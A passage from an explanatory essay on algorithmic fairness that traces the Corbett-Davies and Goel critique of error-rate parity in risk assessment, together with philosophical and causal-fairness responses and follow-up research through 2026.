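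The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, using real rearrests but simulated crimes, since nobody has data on the crimes themselves. Leaving out location helped if they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend. It hurt if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from arrest data which assumption is correct.

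Medicine allows a better test, because hospitals record illness as well as spending. Some health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which understates the needs of Black patients because they tend to receive less care than equally sick white patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 and released a synthetic copy of their hospital data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

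The 2023 paper keeps the advice to consider all the data but adds that it has limits. These limits make auditing harder, because a designer who leaves a useful-looking variable out of a score may be hiding discrimination, as in the redlining example, or may be correcting for bad records. An auditor therefore has to ask how the designer thinks the data came about.

### Accurate scores in an unequal society

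Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes an objection that would apply even if the data were perfect. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), he accepts that Black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes, beyond any bias in arrests, and attributes this to past and present discrimination. He then imagines a risk score that is never wrong. In the Broward County data, using a perfect forecast of violent rearrest would mean detaining 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. The forecast would produce no false positives, so it would pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's. Green thinks using it would still punish Black communities for being forced to live in conditions that produce crime, while making the result look fair.

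Green does not always cite the 2017 paper fairly. He lists it with Northpointe's report among the works that defended COMPAS as fair, although Corbett-Davies and his coauthors had shown how a calibrated score can discriminate. He also gives it as an example of research that rules out structural reform from the start. That is true of the paper's formula, in which a court can only detain or release, but less true of its discussion, which mentions replacing jail with community supervision.

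His own proposals would reduce the difference in risk before anyone reaches court, through better schools, welfare and housing. They would also reduce the harm that follows from a high score, by detaining fewer people and responding to high risk with support. He would still use the usual fairness tests where a decision neither reflects nor deepens a social hierarchy.

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) questioned the choice between detention and release in *Interventions over Predictions*, before the 2018 paper appeared. They criticize the whole debate over accuracy and bias in risk scores. A judge can use a prediction to decide whom not to release, but it gives little guidance on what would make a defendant less dangerous. They trace this limitation to the 1970s, when tools built on fixed facts such as age and criminal record replaced assessments meant to guide treatment. Later tools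 added factors that could change, such as employment and drug use, but designers still chose these factors by how well they predicted reoffending.

Barabas and colleagues borrow an example to show why that is a mistake. Intensive policing causes more rearrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment therefore predicts rearrest, but a course that reduced resentment would not prevent any arrests while the intensive policing continued. They want courts to run randomized trials to find out what works, as Philadelphia did when it compared light and intensive supervision. Machine learning could suggest which interventions to test.

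Corbett-Davies and Goel had answered much of this in 2018. They agreed that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination, but thought it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately. They also distinguished estimating risk from setting policy. A court that knows a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime still has to decide what to do. It might offer rehabilitation, for which they cited Barabas and colleagues, or apply a higher threshold to single parents because jailing them does more harm.

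They repeat this in 2023 and go a step further, proposing to direct help to the people who would benefit most. For the care program Obermeyer studied, the five authors estimated how much enrollment would improve each patient's health. The estimated benefit was almost unrelated to how many chronic conditions the patient already had (a correlation of 0.05), so choosing the sickest patients would be a poor way to reach those who would gain most. The estimates come from a simple regression on synthetic data, so they illustrate the method but should not guide a hospital's decisions.

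This concedes most of what Barabas and colleagues wanted and weakens the claim that a risk score can serve any policy. A score that estimates the chance of violence after release does not show whether treatment, supervision or a text message would lower that chance. A court that wanted to target help would need a different tool, and probably an experiment to build it.

Green's objection is harder to answer by separating estimates from policy, because he thinks introducing the tools makes preventive detention look legitimate and holds back alternatives. The evidence for that is mixed, since many places that adopted the tools also restricted money bail. But he also raises a factual problem for the 2017 formula, citing research by Dobbie and colleagues that found pretrial detention prevents crime in the short term and increases it later, with no net effect. If that holds for high-risk defendants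 too, detention does harm without preventing crime overall, and the rule that maximizes long-run utility would detain nobody.

### What utility leaves out

Immediate utility leaves out the effects on families and neighborhoods that led Huq to propose separate thresholds. It gives no special weight to rights, although Green notes that critics see preventive detention as violating human rights and the rights of the accused. It also does not account for whether a defendant deserves to be jailed. Someone who believes the state may jail people only for what they have done will object to jailing a defendant for a 30% chance of future violence, however many crimes the policy prevents.

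The 2018 paper had conceded the point about wider effects. It mentioned that sending police where a model predicts crime will produce more recorded crime there, and that prosecutors may change their behavior once they know how a tool will treat a case. It also described a theoretical model in which separate hiring thresholds encourage a disadvantaged group to invest in education, until employers no longer need the separate thresholds. The paper had no method for including such effects.

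The 2023 version of "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" divides decisions into two kinds. In the first, people broadly agree on what is valuable, and one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. The paper's example is screening people for diabetes if their risk is at least 1.5%, which would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of about 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Nobody would gain, because some Asian patients would miss a test they need and some white patients would have one they do not need.

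The argument is persuasive for diabetes because the same patient bears the burden of the test and benefits from it. Bail is different because the defendant loses their freedom for the safety of other people. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors therefore defend their approach in 2023 with easier cases than bail, which started the dispute.

Decisions of the second kind involve competing goals. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors imagine a college committee that wants students who will graduate and also wants more students from a disadvantaged group. Members disagree about how much weight to give each goal. A policy is Pareto dominated if another feasible policy does better on every goal, so no member has a reason to choose it. In the paper's simulation, with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, every policy that satisfied any of five fairness rules based on cause and effect was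 dominated. Two of the rules allowed only a lottery in which each applicant had the same chance.

They then prove a general result for three types of rule:

- **Counterfactual equalized odds** requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- **Conditional principal fairness** requires equal admission rates among applicants who would have the same outcomes if admitted and the same outcomes if rejected, and who share certain background features.
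- **Path-specific fairness** requires that admission rates stay the same if one could change applicants' race and let the change act only through chosen causes, such as test scores.

For almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these rules is Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term meaning, roughly, that exceptions exist but the chance of picking one at random is zero.

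The first step in the reasoning is that a good policy must apply a threshold within each group. If it admitted a weaker applicant and rejected a stronger one from the same group, everyone would prefer to swap them. With two groups, there are two thresholds, and two conditions are enough to fix them: the policy must fill the available places, and it must admit future graduates at equal rates across the groups. Requiring equal admission rates among those who would not graduate adds a third condition, which the two thresholds could satisfy only by coincidence.

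By the same count, the theorem does not cover rules that add only one condition, such as equal false positive rates or equal admission rates. A policy that satisfies such a rule can lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors do have a similar result for a rule that equalizes both false positive and false negative rates, the two rates that ProPublica compared. They also prove that, when everyone agrees on the utility, the best policy almost never has equal false positive rates. But when goals compete, the title's claim about mismeasurement is weaker for the simplest fairness tests than for the more elaborate ones.

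The theorem also depends on several assumptions. Everyone must rank the applicants within a group in the same order and agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all. Applicants' value to the college must vary continuously, without large clusters of equally attractive candidates. And admitting one applicant must not change what happens to another. That last assumption is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper's reason for valuing diversity, that students benefit from one another. In the theorem, diversity is only a number of students that the committee wants to increase. Neighborhood harm that grows as more residents go to jail would be equally hard to include.

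"Feasible" here means only that the college has enough places. The better policies may set a different threshold for each group, and if the groups are races, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions is now an obstacle. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors acknowledge the ruling but note that colleges may still pursue economic or geographic diversity. Even so, their position has changed a lot since 2017, because the best policies in their theory no longer have to use a single threshold.

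Their final example returns to the care program, with about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients and room for 2% of them. They trained a model without race to predict who would be in the top tenth for medical costs, and found that it was calibrated for both groups. When they enrolled the patients with the highest predicted risk, 758 of those enrolled turned out to have high costs and 205 were Black. Requiring equal false negative rates, so that the program missed the same share of high-cost patients in each group, reduced these numbers to 747 and 113.

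The rule gave Black patients 92 fewer places because they were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained program already missed a smaller share of those who did. Equalizing the rates meant raising the threshold for Black patients and lowering it for white patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, however, Black patients had lower costs, and all three rules tested (equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates and equal enrollment) enrolled more of them than choosing the patients most likely to have high costs did. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors reply that a hospital could enroll more Black patients in many other ways, and that these three are not special. That is a good argument against treating equal error rates as a goal in themselves, but the example does not show that equalizing them generally harms minorities, since the effect depends on which group has the higher base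 rate.

The comparison also counts high-cost patients as successes, which brings back label bias. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were considerably more likely than white patients to have five or more chronic conditions. A hospital that wanted to treat the sickest patients would first have to change what it predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues had recommended.

Corbett-Davies and his coauthors base these results on a general defense of judging algorithms by their outcomes. They see most fairness tests as rules about procedure, including tests of error rates, which mention outcomes but do not measure whether anyone is better off. They accept that a person might prefer a fair procedure on principle, or because it builds trust, which leads to better outcomes later. But they object that the people who propose the tests have often not given such a reason.

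That is a fair demand, but the Pareto results cannot refute someone who meets it. A committee member who thinks every applicant is owed a certain kind of equal treatment has a goal that the paper left out. That member may still consider a policy worse even if it produces more graduates and more diversity. The paper suggests borrowing from democratic lawmaking to decide which goals count and how much, and it points to surveys that asked Americans how to balance competing aims in government benefit programs. Surveys could also show how much detention people would accept to prevent a crime, but they would not settle the objection from rights, because a right is supposed to protect a defendant even when most people would accept the trade.

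## From 2018 to 2026: the work's standing among fairness researchers

Before publishing the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel presented much of its argument in tutorials that year at two conferences, one on economics and computation (EC) and one on machine learning (ICML). In the paper, they thank those audiences for their feedback. They also thank two researchers whose work the paper examines for their comments. Alexandra Chouldechova had traced the COMPAS gaps to base rates, and Moritz Hardt had co-written a 2016 proposal to equalize error rates. The acknowledgment does not imply that either agreed with the paper's argument.

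### Philosophers on equal error rates

Anyone who rejects utilitarianism could set aside much of the 2017 argument, because it ranks rules by the crime they prevent and the detention they impose. The philosopher Robert Long reaches a similar conclusion about false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) without relying on utilitarianism. He asks what complaint an individual could make about those rates.

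His main example is a teacher who grades papers for two discussion sections of 30 students each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher applies one rubric to everyone and gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2. In each section, 80% of the Bs are correct, so the teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%).

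Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He can complain about the mistake, but Long thinks he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where the teacher would have used the same rubric. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, so that only 75% of its 12 Bs were correct, Filbert would have reason to prefer Section 2, even though Section 2's false positive rate would still be higher (40% against 15%). Long concludes that nobody can call a procedure unfair because of a gap in false positive rates if the gap gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

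Long's example is flawed because its grades are calibrated only for Bs. An A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but only 60% of the time in Section 2. The argument still holds, because if As were correct 80% of the time in both sections, the false positive rates would be about 7% and 47%.

Hellman's exam has a similar structure, but she considered the result unfair to men. One difference is that nobody outside the classroom treats Section 2 students worse. Long allows for this by accepting a higher threshold for a group that suffers more from each mistake, because of the greater harm rather than the group's false positive rate.

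His account of thresholds is also more general than the 2017 formula. Let TP and FP be the values of detaining someone who would reoffend and someone who would not, and let FN and TN be the values of releasing them. Detention is better in expectation when the chance of reoffending is above

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

In the 2017 paper, a true positive has a value of 1 − c, a false positive has a value of −c, and true and false negatives have a value of zero, so the threshold is c. But Long does not require these values to come from adding up welfare. They could reflect desert or rights, though he leaves open whether rights fit into such a calculation. Whatever theory is used to set the threshold, equalizing false positive rates would move it for a reason unrelated to what is at stake for each person.

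Moving the threshold to equalize error rates can also hurt the people it should help. If a county gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest instead of jailing them, equal false positive rates would mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, and fewer of them would get the money. Long suspects that equal rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. For example, if a guide knows that 150 people are short enough for a caving trip but has room for only 120, each should face the same 20% chance of staying behind. Judges cannot hold such a lottery because they do not know which defendants are harmless.

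Long gives calibration more weight than Corbett-Davies and Goel do. Suppose a score of eight means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants. A judge who jails everyone with that score unknowingly applies a lower threshold to Black defendants. Long therefore considers calibration necessary once the thresholds are right. The disagreement is small, since both sides think calibration is desirable but not sufficient.

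Brian Hedden, another philosopher, also argued that fairness does not always require equal error rates. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Loi and Heitz find Long and Hedden's case very persuasive, but argue that fairness does not always require calibration either. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination and adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Under that definition, a practice that involves no hostility or belief in inferiority discriminates only if it leaves a socially significant group worse off than others.

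Calibration matters in their first example, a website that estimates how likely users are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, so users should watch when the chance of liking it is above 50%. If the estimates are accurate for women but not for men, men will choose worse films. Equal error rates would not fix this, because men's mistakes might involve films they had a 10% chance of liking (an average loss of 0.8), while women's involve films they had a 40% chance of liking (an average loss of 0.2).

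In the second example, a judge sets different risk thresholds for men and women so that both sexes have equal error rates, but the resulting "high risk" and "low risk" labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who would not reoffend but stays in prison, and no harm otherwise. Among prisoners who would not reoffend, the average harm is then the same for men and women, so neither sex is worse off.

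The result depends on whether one counts all prisoners or only those who would not reoffend. If 60% of women and 40% of men would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of those women and 20% of those men, the mistakes affect 12% of all women but only 8% of all men. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this and show that a judge could instead equalize the average harm between all female and all male prisoners, still without calibration. A woman may still object if she stays in prison at a risk level at which the judge would release a man. Long's theory supports her if the stakes are the same for both, because he looks at the threshold each person faces, while Loi and Heitz look at the average harm to each group.

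### The dispute over causal definitions

Counterfactual fairness, the best-known fairness rule based on cause and effect, requires that an applicant have the same chance of admission as if their race, and everything race affects, such as schooling and test scores, had been different.

The 2023 paper's theorem that several such rules almost always lead to Pareto dominated policies comes from an earlier paper by Corbett-Davies's four coauthors, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022). The earlier paper also explains why counterfactual fairness can force a college to hold a lottery. Suppose a college sees only race and test scores. The rule requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the applicants this person might have been with a different race. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average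 can be that high only if all of those possible applicants have the same chance. If a different race could have led to any score, they include everyone in the other group, so everyone in that group has the highest chance. Every applicant in the first group must match that group's average, so the college has to admit everyone with equal probability.

If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score. The exception is when a change of race would move every applicant's score by the same number of points, because two thresholds that far apart would satisfy the rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this is rare because race probably affects scores in complex ways.

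Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, cite these results as a caution and make the bolder claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to equal selection rates. Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, shows in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that equal selection rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

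Silva also separates predictions from decisions, which bears on the theorem even though he is answering other papers. In his view, counterfactual fairness limits what information a prediction may use, and a college can then combine the prediction with other goals, such as a minimum number of disadvantaged students. Nilforoshan and colleagues apply counterfactual fairness to the admission decision itself, as earlier papers had done, and Silva concedes that his own team had used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably. His distinction avoids the theorem, but it also means that a fair prediction no longer guarantees a fair decision.

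Silva defends counterfactual fairness with the example of two law school applicants who have the same score, one of whom has a disability that limits study time. A counterfactually fair prediction is based on what each would have scored with and without the disability, so it ranks the disabled applicant at least as high. He admits that this student may still be less likely to graduate, because the disability will keep making study harder. That is close to Corbett-Davies and Goel's worry about rules that ignore real risk. Silva would have society share the burden of failure, for example by making it easier to transfer to another course or by subsidizing loans to disadvantaged business owners.

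Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, begin closer to Corbett-Davies. At a minimum, they require that people who would benefit equally from a treatment have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. With a limited budget, the best policy treats those with the largest expected benefit first, so the same threshold applies to everyone.

In their invented example, surgeons can operate on half of their cancer patients, and sicker patients benefit more. A single threshold selects 75% of the men and 25% of the women, because regular screening detects women's cancers earlier. If the surgeons consider this an unfair reason for women to receive fewer operations, they can estimate how ill each woman would have been without earlier detection and use that estimate to rank her. Men and women then receive equal shares of the operations.

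The example's equations imply that operating on the sickest half of each sex saves about 11.6 patients in every 100, while a single threshold saves about 12.5. It is also hard to see why being diagnosed earlier, which is an advantage, should entitle women to operations that would help men more.

But the adjusted policy is not Pareto dominated if the surgeons value both survival and the number of women treated, because no other policy could save more patients while operating on as many women. This result holds because Plečko and Bareinboim assume that women would stay in the same order of severity without screening, which fixes exactly how ill each would have been. Their assumption resembles the uniform shift in test scores that Nilforoshan and colleagues treat as an exception. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether such assumptions are realistic, and Silva points out that even experiments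 generally cannot test them.

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), the same two researchers argue that equal selection rates and predictive parity, a measure related to calibration, lie on one spectrum. They say the right point on it depends on which causes of a disparity count as a business necessity, a defense employers can use in disparate impact cases.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), which cites both the 2017 paper and Nilforoshan and colleagues, accepts the broader point that fairness constraints involve trade-offs. It finds that causal fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. To measure the effect of each constraint, its method removes the causal paths from race to a prediction one at a time and compares the lost accuracy with the reduction in disparity. A designer can then remove the paths that give the largest reduction in disparity for the accuracy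 lost.

They also report that other researchers have found negligible trade-offs in practice. Part of their explanation is that perfect predictions have equal error rates across groups, so equalizing the rates may involve little trade-off when predictions are good. Predictions of violent crime are far from perfect, which may help explain why the 2017 paper found a trade-off.

### From critique to design

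Goel continued the work with new co-authors. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) draw on the 2023 paper to advise people who build algorithms, and they thank Corbett-Davies for helpful conversations.

The researchers use health survey data on 18,000 Americans to compare diabetes scores that include race and ethnicity with scores based only on age and body mass index. Under the race-blind scores, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they did not need. The Broward County data had contained no such evidence against race-blind scores. The researchers concede that using race in medicine may encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between groups, and that this harm could outweigh the benefit.

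Another example is free rides to court, which could save people from arrest for missing a hearing. In a simulation with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents, the Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the most efficient policy gets 730 more people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. If Black residents get half of the rides, the increase is 710.

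Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose between such policies. Only 19% chose the most efficient one, and the most popular option divided rides according to the makeup of the population. Because the imagined population was half Black and half white, that option gives both groups rides at equal rates, a rule the researchers criticize. They object to designers imposing it as a formula, but not to people choosing it once they know the trade-off. The poll is small, but it suggests that equal rates can reflect what people want.

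They also accept that comparing error rates is sometimes useful. Speech recognition software made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, probably because its training data included too few Black speakers. They consider this comparison useful because there is little reason to expect one group's speech to be much harder to transcribe, whereas in risk assessment the groups' underlying risks often differ. For problems like the one in speech recognition, they recommend collecting better data, and cite a 2022 paper that Corbett-Davies co-wrote on dividing a limited data budget between groups.

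### Research and practice in 2025 and 2026

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues wrote in 2023 that designers in many fields commonly followed the fairness rules that their paper criticized. Recent research still uses these rules. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), which proposes a new way to train fair models, lists equal selection rates and equality of opportunity among its measures. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also organizes group fairness around parity measures, though it includes the equal predictive values that Northpointe defended. Researchers still cite the 2023 paper, as *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) does, but this doesn't show that the critique has changed how people audit algorithms.

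*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points to a practical reason why the test of equal selection rates survives. Organizations and legal frameworks widely use it where nobody has reliable records of the true outcome. An employer can count how many men and women it hired without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. Corbett-Davies's alternative requires an accurate estimate of that performance, so it is hardest to apply where such records are missing. The paper recommends improving legal frameworks that rely on equal selection rates, rather than defending the practice as it stands.
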